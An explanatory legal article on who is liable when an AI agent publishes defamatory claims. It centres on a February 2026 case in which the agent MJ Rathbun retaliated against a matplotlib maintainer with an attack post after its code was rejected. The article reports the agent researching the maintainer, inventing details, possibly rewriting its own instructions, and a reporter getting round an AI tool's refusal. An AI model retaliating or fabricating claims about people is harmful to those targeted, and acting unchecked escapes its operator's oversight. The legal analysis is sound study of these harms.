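# Who Is Liable When an AI Agent Publishes Defamatory Claims

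## The parties behind an AI agent and the law of defamation

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. It developed around human speakers and, later, printers and broadcasters, and is poorly suited to AI agents. An AI agent here means software built on a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as posting online, without a person approving each step. It can research someone, write something false and damaging about them and put it on a public website before any human has read it. Courts have so far ruled almost entirely on chatbots and AI search summaries, but in February 2026 an agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of the software library matplotlib after the agent's code was rejected.

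Whether anyone is liable for a post like that depends on what each party did to produce it and what a victim must prove against that party under defamation law.

### How an agent's post comes about

Suppose a man who runs a home repair website sets up an AI agent to write about local tradespeople. The agent publishes a post that names a roofer and falsely states that she has a conviction for fraud.

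A language model produced the words, and the company that trained it is the *model developer*. On its own, a model only turns input text into output text. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes this exchange as complete once the model has produced its output, leaving the user free to decide what to do with it.

The *framework developer* writes the layer of software that turns the model into an agent. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source framework that runs continuously on its user's own machine. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, describes the model inside OpenClaw as a replaceable part, which can be Claude, GPT-4, Gemini or a model running locally. The framework supplies tools for acting on outside services, which *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) counts among the main differences from a standard chatbot. Outsiders contribute more abilities through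 "skills", which are installable packages of instructions and code. OpenClaw's open marketplace for skills had over 40,000 entries by April 2026.

The website owner is the *operator*, the person or organisation that sets an agent up, gives it instructions and accounts, and keeps it running. He tells the agent what to write about and gives it the login to his blog. OpenClaw keeps some of these instructions in a text file called SOUL.md and includes them in every call to the model. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) points out that their effect depends on how the model interprets them, because no hard-coded check enforces them. An instruction never to accuse anyone of a crime therefore makes an accusation less likely but doesn't block it.

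An agent can publish an accusation without anyone asking it to. By default, a scheduler runs an OpenClaw agent every 30 minutes and starts a list of recurring tasks. The framework sends the model those tasks, along with material the agent has gathered, and the model returns text. The agent "decides" to publish only in the sense that this text calls for the blogging tool, and the framework then runs the tool and posts the accusation online.

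Some of an agent's instructions may not come from its operator. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, describes how an OpenClaw agent comes to post there. After the operator installs a Moltbook skill, the agent fetches a file of instructions from Moltbook's server every half hour and follows them. It checks the feed and may comment or write a new post. The file includes the statement that "communities need participation to thrive". Even an operator who read everything at installation would not have read the instructions the server sends a month later.

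The last party in the chain is the *hosting platform*, the service that stores the text and shows it to readers, such as a blogging service, a code-sharing site or a social network.

| Party | What it controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, and access to the model where the developer hosts it | If it hosts the model: the text going in and out, and the account behind each call |
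| Framework developer | The tools, the schedule and the default permissions | Ordinarily nothing of a particular run, if the software sits on the operator's machine |
| Operator | The goal, instructions, accounts, choice of model and off switch | Whatever the agent stores and posts, if he looks |
| Hosting platform | Whether the post stays up | The post and the account that made it |
| Roofer and other readers | None of the steps | The post |

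The gaps in the right-hand column matter in a lawsuit. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a victim who can see the harm but not the account behind it, while the company hosting the model has the account in its logs but cannot see what the agent did in the outside world. If the operator runs the model on his own computer, there is no hosting company with logs to consult.

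*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes from a similar chain that no single actor has complete information, and that placing the full regulatory burden on any one of them would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. This fits a bank that buys an AI service built on someone else's model. It is less persuasive for the website owner, who did not train the model and could not have predicted the sentence about the roofer, but who chose the task, supplied the account and could have asked to see drafts. The roles can also overlap, since one company may train the model, write the agent software and run the agent itself.

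### What the roofer would have to prove

American courts often start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of judge-made law. A Rhode Island opinion on Justia quotes its elements of defamation: "a false and defamatory statement concerning another", an unprivileged publication to a third party, fault amounting to at least negligence, and damages, unless the law allows a claim without proof of special harm.

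Open Casebook's *Defamation*, using the Restatement's wording, defines a statement as defamatory if it harms someone's reputation so as to lower them in the community's estimation or to deter others from dealing with them. It must also be a statement of fact. An Arizona practice guide on vLex requires that it be provably false and "of and concerning" the plaintiff, and excludes opinion. "She has a conviction for fraud" is a statement of fact because anyone can check it against court records, while "She is the worst roofer in town" is almost certainly opinion. A post can be "of and concerning" the plaintiff without giving her full name if readers can identify her.

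In defamation law, *publication* means communicating the statement to at least one person other than its subject. A private email to one customer is enough, but an unread draft in the agent's folder is not.

An agent's post is *libel*, which is defamation in writing, rather than *slander*, which is defamation by speech. The roofer must normally show harm as well, but the law presumes harm from some obviously damaging accusations, which lawyers call *defamation per se*. These are traditionally accusations of a serious crime, misconduct or incompetence in one's trade, a loathsome disease, or sexual misconduct. A false claim that someone was convicted of fraud falls into at least the first category. At common law, a plaintiff whose case fell outside these categories had to prove a financial loss, as CALI's *Introduction to Defamation’s Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)* explains. The details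 vary from state to state.

American defamation law has changed most in its treatment of *fault*. Historically, a publisher was liable for a defamatory falsehood however careful it had been. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. The Court later extended the rule to public figures, and it still stands. Law360's *High Court Rejects Dershowitz's Appeal To Revive CNN Suit* reports that the Court declined to revisit the rule in June 2026, when it rejected Alan Dershowitz's appeal to revive his $300 million suit against CNN.

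Private people have to prove less than public figures. Under the US Supreme Court's 1974 decision in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.*, states may set their own standard for private people as long as they require some fault. States usually choose *negligence*, a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take. Whether someone is a public figure depends on their part in the particular controversy. Gertz was a lawyer who had served on city committees, and the Court still treated him as a private figure. A roofer with no role in any public dispute would also be a private figure.

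Under the same decision, a private plaintiff who proves only negligence may recover for actual injury, but the US Supreme Court reserved presumed and punitive damages for those who prove actual malice. The Court later relaxed that limit for statements on purely private matters. When the subject is one of public concern, even a plaintiff claiming defamation per se must therefore prove actual injury or actual malice to recover damages.

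Two suits against the same newspaper suggest how much the plaintiff's status can matter. In April 2025 a jury found the New York Times not liable to Sarah Palin, the former vice-presidential candidate, over an editorial that wrongly linked her to a mass shooting, according to JURIST's *US jury finds New York Times not liable for libel* (2025). In August 2026 an Alabama jury awarded $9.25 million to Kai Spears, a college basketball player whom the Times had wrongly placed at the scene of a fatal shooting, according to Fortune's *New York Times correction over a college basketball player wrongly named* (2026). Palin had to prove actual malice. The court treated Spears as a private figure, The Daily Wire reported, so negligence was enough for liability. The cases also differed in other ways, and the Spears award may shrink because $7.5 million of it was punitive, and Kennedy, in *Times v. Sullivan*,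 expects the newspaper to appeal that part.

### Three routes to a defendant

The roofer cannot sue the agent, which is not a legal person, has no money and cannot appear in court. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah deny AI legal personhood by statute, and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures with such laws or bills. An Ohio bill, as introduced in 2025, would also bar AI systems from bearing liability and hold their users liable, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the duty must fall on someone else because an agent cannot owe one. According to Yao, California's AB 316 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability merely by pleading that the system acted autonomously.

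A claim can reach a person or company by three routes.

- **Its own publication or carelessness.** The roofer argues that the operator published the accusation by setting up an agent to post on his blog, and that he was careless in letting it post unread. She might say something similar of a developer whose product made such accusations likely.
- **Vicarious liability.** This is liability for another's wrong because of one's relationship to the wrongdoer, without any fault of one's own. An employer pays when a delivery driver runs someone over on the job, even if the employer hired and trained the driver with care. Whether software can take the driver's place is in dispute.
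- **Responsibility as an intermediary.** This is the route to the hosting platform, which carried the words without writing them. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, recalls the old division between a phone company, which is not liable for what callers say, and a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints. Online hosts fall somewhere between the two. In the United States a 1996 statute, Section 230, shields them from most claims over other people's content, while an EU host can lose its protection if it knows of illegal content and fails to act.

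The lack of a human author is less of an obstacle to the first route than it may seem. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that defamation has always depended on culpability and publication, not on whether the defendant composed the words. His example is a 1983 Georgia case in which a phone company faced libel liability for a directory misprint that changed a repair shop's slogan from "Get it in gear" to "Get it in rear", though nobody had meant to write those words. Dickinson concludes that existing law can deal with false statements by language models without a new statute.

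Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported in October that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts warn US law may not cover rogue agents. Dickinson has the stronger argument on authorship, but his analysis concerns a company that both creates a language model and delivers its statements to the public, as the phone company both printed and distributed its directory. With an agent, different parties can perform these functions. The operator published the accusation but may not have expected it, and the model developer shaped the system that produced it but posted nothing. The roofer must show that one defendant both published the accusation and was at fault, or find a doctrine that lets her combine one party's publication with another's fault.

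### Chatbots and agents

That separation is one reason to be careful with the decided cases. The best-known American ruling, *Walters v. OpenAI*, arose after a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and it falsely answered that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, only Riehl received the answer. He was shown warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, did not believe the claim at first, and established within 90 minutes that it was false.

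Almost none of this would apply to the roofer's case. The website may have hundreds of visitors, who asked no question, agreed to no terms of use, and may not know that software wrote what they are reading. A chatbot's user can also keep a false answer from spreading by not repeating it, but when an agent posts without review, no one has the chance to stop a false claim before it reaches readers.

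The chatbot cases also involve fewer parties. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) observes that a leading analysis of libel by chatbot, by the law professor Eugene Volokh, considers only two possible parties, the user and the company. The same is true of *Starbuck v. Google*, where Google could not point to a separate operator who had chosen the task and supplied the account. The activist Robby Starbuck sued over false statements Google's AI had made about him, and in July 2026 Google failed to have the suit dismissed at an early stage, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

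A chatbot ruling may apply to an agent on one element of defamation but not another. The Georgia court found that OpenAI was not at fault, partly because the company had gone to great lengths to reduce false output. A model developer could make the same argument if an agent running on its model libelled someone, but that argument would not help an operator who had let the agent post without reading what it wrote.

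## The attack on a matplotlib maintainer in February 2026

The closest real example of an operator letting an agent post unread is from February 2026. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, published an attack of about 1,100 words on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The operator later claimed not to have read the post before it went up.

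Much of the public record comes from Shambaugh, who is not a neutral witness. He described the affair in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent's own posts and its activity on GitHub, the code-sharing site where it submitted its work, were also public, but the operator's account is much harder to check.

### From rejected code to published attack

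The agent sent matplotlib a *pull request*, a proposal to change a project's code. The request swapped one function for a faster equivalent in three places, and the agent reported a 36% speed-up. Shambaugh closed the request. Low-quality AI submissions had been straining the project's reviewers, so matplotlib required any submission of new code to involve a human who could show that they understood the change.

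The project also refused the change because it had set the task aside for beginners. Shambaugh wrote in his second post that he had found the improvement himself, and had spent longer benchmarking it and writing it up than he would have spent fixing the code. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having, so they wouldn't have merged the change from anyone.

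The agent then researched Shambaugh and posted a log of its actions on its blog, titled *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It searched his GitHub history, found at least seven performance improvements that matplotlib had accepted from him, and contrasted one of his speed-ups, of 25%, with its own of 36%. The log's "Counterattack" section lists a "scathing blog post", its publication on the agent's website, and a comment on the closed pull request linking to the post. The first link didn't work, so the agent deleted the comment and posted a new one. One of the lessons at the end of the log is "Research is weaponizable".

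The agent's post was titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It claimed that Shambaugh had closed the request because he felt threatened by an AI, and it accused him of insecurity, prejudice and protecting "his little fiefdom". According to The Shamblog, the agent searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as true. Much of the post was about his motives. Readers can't look these up as they could a fraud conviction, which bears on whether the post stated facts or opinion.

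The agent soon published an apology. In Longterm Wiki's copy, the post is dated 11 February, the same date as the attack, and begins "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer". The attack stayed online, and in the following days the agent kept submitting code to other projects and writing about its experience.

About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog rather than to his reply or the full GitHub discussion. His estimate is rough and covers only the comments he happened to read, but it makes sense that readers would more readily believe an accusation they found without its context.

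Shambaugh was also better prepared than most victims would be. He already knew the author was an AI agent, understood how such agents worked, and had time to draft a public answer the same day. The roofer from the earlier example might not learn of such a post until customers stopped calling.

### The set-up, as the operator described it

Six days after the attack, someone claiming to be the agent's operator posted an anonymous statement on its blog. Shambaugh reproduced much of it in his fourth post on The Shamblog. The operator called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent's job was to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes.

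The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the operator's own files. The operator switched between several models from several providers so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing. Any logs would therefore be split between the providers, and no outsider knows which model produced the attack.

The agent ran on scheduled tasks, checking GitHub for mentions of its name, looking for new projects, submitting code and answering comments. The operator had also told it to set up a website and blog often about its work, so that the operator could read the blog "rather then getting messages". The agent's progress reports were therefore public posts, which the operator could read only once they were published.

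The operator said their supervision consisted of replies of five to ten words, including "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the negative reaction to the matplotlib attack, the operator replied only "you should act more professional", according to the statement.

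The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, its file of standing instructions. It opens by telling the agent that it is "a scientific programming God". Further down come these lines:

- "Have strong opinions."
- "Don't stand down." The text goes on to tell the agent not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it.
- "Call things out."
- "Champion Free Speech."

The main restraint, under the heading "The Only Real Rule", is an instruction not to be an asshole or leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." No line requires the agent to check a claim about a person before publishing it, or to ask before naming anyone.

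Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. It is also not entirely clear who wrote it. OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to edit its own instructions, and the operator did not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. The agent had also spent time early on at Moltbook, where it would have taken in text from other agents.

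The operator wrote "I did not instruct it to attack your GH profile" and "I did not review the blog post prior to it posting". Between these two denials, the published statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator probably left out a "not", since the clause otherwise contradicts the rest of the statement, but a lawyer would question the operator about it under oath.

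The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a conditional apology from the same statement: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and its GitHub account became inactive around the time he published his fourth post. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, because he wanted a public record of what happened.

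None of this account can be verified. The statement appeared on the agent's own blog, so its writer presumably controlled that blog. But the instructions, the short replies and the personality file all depend on the claims of an anonymous person with a reason to play down their role. The file matches a version that the agent published, apart from several missing lines at the end, but this is weak support because the operator could have supplied both.

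### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and posted the attack without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The figures are his own judgement, and he laid out the evidence for each on The Shamblog.

His first evidence that the agent acted autonomously is the timing of its activity. He used GitHub records to reconstruct 59 hours of unbroken activity, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night. The Shamblog places the attack eight hours into that stretch. The agent researched and wrote posts of around 1,000 words back to back, faster than a person could have done by hand. The posts were also full of habits typical of AI text, while the operator's statement rambled and had spelling mistakes. The statement used curly apostrophes,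 while the posts used straight ones.

This is good evidence that a human didn't type everything, but much weaker evidence that no human sent an instruction. The operator could message the agent at any point during the 59 hours, and a single line such as "write a post about him" would have left the same pattern on GitHub. To judge whether that happened, Shambaugh had to rely on the agent's behaviour. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like trolling, and the attack stayed up after the apology, which suggests that nobody was monitoring the blog.

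He also counted as evidence comments in which the agent said the operator's corrective guidance came after the incident. These comments deserve little weight. In one of them, which The Shamblog reproduces, the agent argued that a boss who corrects an employee only afterwards "bears less responsibility" than one who preaches restraint beforehand. In the same thread, it claimed to have deployed itself. A model can generate a plausible account of its own history whether or not it is true, and Shambaugh himself had earlier warned against relying much on this agent's account.

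Within the 75%, Shambaugh saw a range of possibilities. At one end, the operator wrote a combative personality file and the attack was a predictable result, even if nobody intended it. Lines such as "Your a scientific programming God!" look like a human wrote them in a hurry. At the other end, the agent rewrote the file bit by bit until it produced this behaviour. Shambaugh's own view was somewhere in between. He thought the operator started the file, the agent added to it, and the operator later found the uproar too interesting to stop.

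The case for a directed attack rests mostly on gaps in the evidence. The only activity logs are GitHub's, the operator is anonymous, and the personality file may be fabricated. The operator might have wanted attention, or wanted to make OpenClaw agents look more independent than they are. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story spreading on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. If the operator created it, that would suggest a financial motive, but Shambaugh thought unconnected opportunists were more likely responsible. He took the operator's decision to come forward as a sign of honesty, but the six-day wait as a sign of dishonesty.

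He explained the last 5% by noting that no agent had been known to do this before and that people do pose as bots. He cited an early Tsinghua University study that attributed an estimated 54% of activity on Moltbook to humans.

Shambaugh considered it secondary whether the operator had ordered the attack, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. The question would matter a good deal more in a lawsuit, since an operator who ordered the attack would be in much the same position as anyone who has a false story written and published. *Incident 1373* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified.

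### Ars Technica's invented quotations

On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack that attributed quotations to Shambaugh he had never written. One read "AI agents can research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale". The site retracted the article, and its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised on 15 February for the quotations, which an AI tool had fabricated.

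TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) gives the explanation of Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the article. Edwards said he was ill with COVID when he tried to use an experimental AI tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog post. The tool refused because the post's discussion of harassment violated its content policy. Edwards then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase instead of Shambaugh's words, and did not check it against the original. Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* reports that Edwards took "full responsibility", said his co-author had no part in the error, and lost his job by the end of the month.

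In both cases a language model produced false material about the same man that reached the public within days. But Ars Technica had a named reporter who chose to use the text, an editor who took responsibility for it, a written policy against such use, and a corporate owner, Condé Nast. A victim would have known whom to complain to and, if necessary, whom to sue. The Shamblog treats the retraction as an example of accountability working properly, and contrasts it with an agent that nobody could trace.

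The comparison is a little generous to human editors, since a person could have checked the quotations and didn't. But that failure is easy to describe in the usual terms of defamation law, because checking quotations against an available source is an ordinary step in a reporter's job. If the operator's account is true, there was no such step with MJ Rathbun. The Ars Technica quotations also might not have supported a claim, since the one above is rather bland and would hardly have damaged his reputation.

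### Later incidents and lawsuits

A month later, another agent wrote publicly about people who had rejected its work. TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026, and the site's editors blocked it indefinitely for running bot scripts without approval. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* quotes a 12 March blog post in which the agent called the block "Fair" but still complained about it. The agent had also filed a conduct complaint against human editors, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*.

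The Wikipedia agent's complaint was milder than the attack on the matplotlib maintainer. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, the agent objected that editors had "interrogated" it about whether it was real enough to have chosen its topics. That is a grievance rather than an accusation of wrongdoing. The more useful difference for a would-be plaintiff is that this agent had a known operator, whom IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent.

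Lawsuits over AI-generated falsehoods are becoming more common, but the known ones don't resolve what happens when an agent publishes by itself. *Starbuck v. Google* concerns Google's own AI tools. *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, November 2026) describes a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case that tests AI-generated content, but that category also includes text that a person prompts, reads and then posts.

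No lawsuit over the MJ Rathbun post is publicly known, and no court has ruled on whether it was defamatory. Shambaugh and several press reports call it defamation, but to win a lawsuit he would have had to prove the legal elements of defamation and find someone to sue. He found a few clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

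## When an agent's text counts as a published statement of fact

To win a defamation suit, Shambaugh would first have had to show that the post stated false facts about him. The roofer could use a clean court record to show that what was said about him was false. But most of the attack on Shambaugh consisted of claims about his character and motives, which are much harder to prove or disprove.

### Opinions that imply false facts

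Calling a statement an opinion doesn't protect it. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court considered a newspaper column suggesting that a high-school wrestling coach had lied under oath about a brawl at a match. The newspaper said this was the columnist's opinion, but the Court declined to create a separate constitutional privilege for opinion. It held that readers could take the column to mean that the coach had committed perjury, a claim that evidence can prove or disprove.

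"I think the roofer is a crook" may be defamatory if readers would assume the writer knows of some fraud. The risk is lower when the writer gives reasons. Suppose the post says the roofer charged $9,000 for a roof that leaked within a week, and calls her a crook for it. Readers can judge for themselves whether the insult is fair, and courts normally protect it if the price and the leak are real. If the agent made up the leak, she can sue.

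A text can also make a false claim by combining true facts. Browning (2026), in *Libel by Chatbot?*, calls one version "libel by juxtaposition". His example is Jeffery Battle, an aerospace lecturer, whom Microsoft's Bing confused with Jeffrey Leon Battle, a man convicted after trying to join the Taliban. Each half of Bing's summary was accurate about one of the two men, but joining the halves with "However" made the lecturer appear to be the convict. An agent that searched for the roofer's name and found another woman's fraud conviction could make the same mistake. Browning also describes "libel by omission", where a text's statements are accurate but it leaves out a fact that would change their meaning.

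The legal test for whether text states a fact depends on how a reader would understand it. Browning, a retired Texas appeals judge, describes the test as whether the words could reasonably appear to state or imply an objective fact, whatever the defendant calls them. "She has a conviction for fraud" reads the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Some people argue that a language model can't assert facts because it only predicts the next word, but the test doesn't depend on how the text was produced.

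### The matplotlib attack, claim by claim

The agent criticized Shambaugh in the post, in a comment on the closed pull request, and in its log for that day. Some of its claims would support a lawsuit much better than others.

- **Shambaugh "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors".** 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes this from the post. It is a factual claim, but it is close to the truth, since Shambaugh had closed the request with the explanation that the task was for human contributors. The wording does make a project policy sound like one man's whim. Even so, being strict about AI code would hardly disgrace a maintainer.
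- **"This is ego and insecurity, not project protection".** This is how Rathbun summed up the argument in the log. A person's motives can be a matter of fact, but courts usually treat a guess about them as opinion if readers can see what the guess is based on. Here they could look up the closed request.
- **"Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib".** The agent wrote this in its comment on the pull request, which Willison (2026) reproduces. It is almost certainly opinion, because there is no agreed way to test it.
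- **The hypocrisy charge.** The log contrasts the agent's rejected speed-up with a smaller one that matplotlib had accepted from Shambaugh. But the agent had not measured its 36% itself. In the copy of the request at Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, it takes the figure from the benchmarks in Shambaugh's own write-up of the task. They also included a second test, in which the gain was only 24%.
- **The invented personal details.** Shambaugh said that the post presented made-up details about him as true. These are the easiest claims to check, but each would also have to damage his reputation. A wrong hobby or home town is false without being defamatory.

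A court would probably dismiss most of this as opinion. The hypocrisy charge is a stronger basis for a claim than it looks, because the contrast suggests that Shambaugh blocked a rival's better discovery, when the discovery was his own. That is close to the libel by omission in Browning. The claim is still much weaker than the roofer's, since a judge could easily see the whole thing as a quarrel about code review.

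### Walters v. OpenAI

*Walters v. OpenAI* is the fullest American ruling on whether AI text states facts. In May 2023 Fred Riehl, the editor of a gun news site, was researching a real lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), Riehl already had a copy of the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. He pasted parts of it into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint, and it replied that it could not go online or open documents.

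Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary of a quite different case. The summary described the radio host Mark Walters as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer and said the lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. Walters had held neither post, and the real complaint did not mention him. When Riehl asked for the passage about Walters and then for the full complaint, ChatGPT made up both, and the fake complaint had the wrong case number, as Browning recounts. Riehl then contacted the foundation's executive vice-president, who confirmed that the accusation was false.

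Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court. Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 without explaining why, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reported. In May 2025, after the two sides gathered evidence, she granted OpenAI summary judgment, finding no factual dispute that needed a trial. She gave three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

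Cason first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as "actual facts" about Walters. ChatGPT's replies had included statements that it could not open the link and that the lawsuit was more recent than its information. OpenAI warned in its terms of use that output could be incorrect and advised users to check it, and it displayed another warning on screen. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses", and he did not believe this one.

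Browning objects that the legal standard is how a reasonable reader would understand the text, and that such a reader might have known less about the lawsuit than Riehl did. This is a fair criticism of the weight Cason gave to Riehl's own disbelief. It is a less persuasive criticism of Cason's reliance on the warnings, because anyone in that conversation would have seen them.

On fault, Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done or how OpenAI had fallen short. OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts to prevent errors "industry-leading", and Walters did not try to rebut this. He argued instead that it was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, since OpenAI knew the chatbot made things up. Cason rejected this because it would make OpenAI liable for every error no matter how careful the company was, which is strict liability rather than negligence. She also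 held that Walters, whose show reached 1.2 million people in each 15-minute segment, was a public figure, at least on gun rights. He therefore had to prove actual malice, and he had not proved even negligence.

Walters's damages claim failed largely because he admitted in his deposition that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking actual damages. Cason held that these admissions rebutted any presumption of harm from a false accusation of crime. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires.

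Other courts don't have to follow a Georgia trial judge, and this case gives them little reason to. Walters would have lost on damages whatever the judge thought about meaning. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, calls the lawsuit "terrible" and thinks it offers only limited insight into when AI companies might be liable. Haynes Boone lists several facts that would make a harder case:

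- many people receive the statement
- a reader believes it
- others repeat it
- the victim tells the company about it
- the victim can prove a financial loss.

An agent's post about the roofer could easily involve all five.

OpenAI argued that the case needed no special rule for AI. It told the court that the outcome "would be the same if it involved a newspaper, book, or blog", as quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. If that is right, a court should judge an agent's blog post by how that blog's readers would understand it.

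### Warnings the reader never saw

OpenAI's warnings affected how the output would be understood because Riehl had seen them. The roofer's customers have seen no warning and may not know that a machine wrote the page, so the defence about meaning that worked in *Walters* would fail here.

The model developer's warning does reach the operator, but it is more likely to hurt him than help him. In *Walters*, the developer's terms advised users to evaluate output for accuracy, "including by using human review". An operator who accepted such terms and then let an agent post without reviewing its text would have ignored a direct warning.

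AI search summaries fall between the two situations, because their readers may see a warning but often have no reason to doubt the answer. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), Google told a federal judge in Illinois in January that, given the disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe its AI Overviews conveyed facts. Google also cited its warnings when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google*.

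It's difficult to maintain that no reasonable reader would believe an AI-generated statement if customers acted on it, as Wolf River Electric alleges its customers did. The Minnesota solar company says they cancelled contracts after an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* points out that the false statement went to the general public and appeared beside cited sources, which made it look reliable.

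General warnings may also lose force over time. Inforrm, a British media-law blog, suggested in July 2026 that the more people trust AI, the harder it will be to assume that a reasonable user disbelieves it. Browning goes further, arguing that everyone knows newspapers make mistakes and this has never protected a newspaper from a libel suit. He is probably right about a standing notice that AI can make mistakes, but a specific warning is different. ChatGPT's message that it could not open the document gave Riehl a reason to doubt any summary of it.

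An operator might instead label the agent's account as automated. Readers of the matplotlib attack could tell without a label that an AI agent had written it, because the author complained about how Shambaugh treated AI agents. Some commenters still took the agent's side. With a label, readers know that an agent wrote the text, but they may still assume that it checked the facts, particularly when the text contains links and figures.

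A blunter label, such as "This account posts unchecked claims about real people, many of them false," might do more. It would come closer to the warnings in *Walters*, provided it appeared on every post and not just on a profile page. It would work best for an account that readers already treat as a joke. On a site that offers advice about local tradespeople, readers would struggle to reconcile the label with the site's purpose, and a court might see it as an admission that the operator knew about the problem. The label can also disappear when someone screenshots the post or quotes a sentence from it.

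### Who has to read it

Publication requires a reader other than the subject. A public web page is likely to have one, but some pages get no visitors, so the roofer should be ready to name a reader, such as a customer who cancelled after seeing the post. Shambaugh could have done this easily, because strangers were arguing about the post within days. The agent had also linked to it from the closed pull request, where other people following the project could find it.

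Someone defamed in an agent's blog post can prove publication more easily than someone defamed by a chatbot. Inforrm notes that chatbot answers can vary considerably between users, which makes it hard to tell how many people saw a particular falsehood. Every visitor to a blog post sees the same text.

A statement can count as published even if only one person reads it. According to Quinn Emanuel, even a chatbot's answer to a single user may count if the law treats the company as the speaker. *Walters* did not settle that point, because the final ruling rested on grounds other than OpenAI's early argument that ChatGPT's output was not publication at all. The size of the audience still affects the damages, and there may be nothing to compensate if the only reader doesn't believe the claim.

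It is less clear whether text counts as published if only machines read it. Search engines use software to copy web pages, and AI agents read one another's posts on Moltbook. The traditional definition of publication requires a human reader, and a program that stores a sentence about the roofer does not form a lower opinion of her. Text that no human ever sees is therefore probably unpublished. A post on Moltbook may still count as published, because humans also use the site.

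A false statement that only machines read could still do real damage. Suppose a homeowner asks an AI assistant for three good local roofers, and the assistant leaves one off the list because it found the false report of her conviction. If it tells the homeowner why, a human has now received the accusation, but the evidence is in a private chat that the roofer will never see. If it gives no reason, she has lost the job without anyone reading the accusation. She could argue that the assistant received the statement on the homeowner's behalf, much as a secretary might open a letter. The comparison is imperfect because a secretary is a person whose opinion of the roofer can change. Defamation law protects what other people think of someone, so it applies poorly when software makes the choice and nobody forms an opinion.

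### Repetition by people and machines

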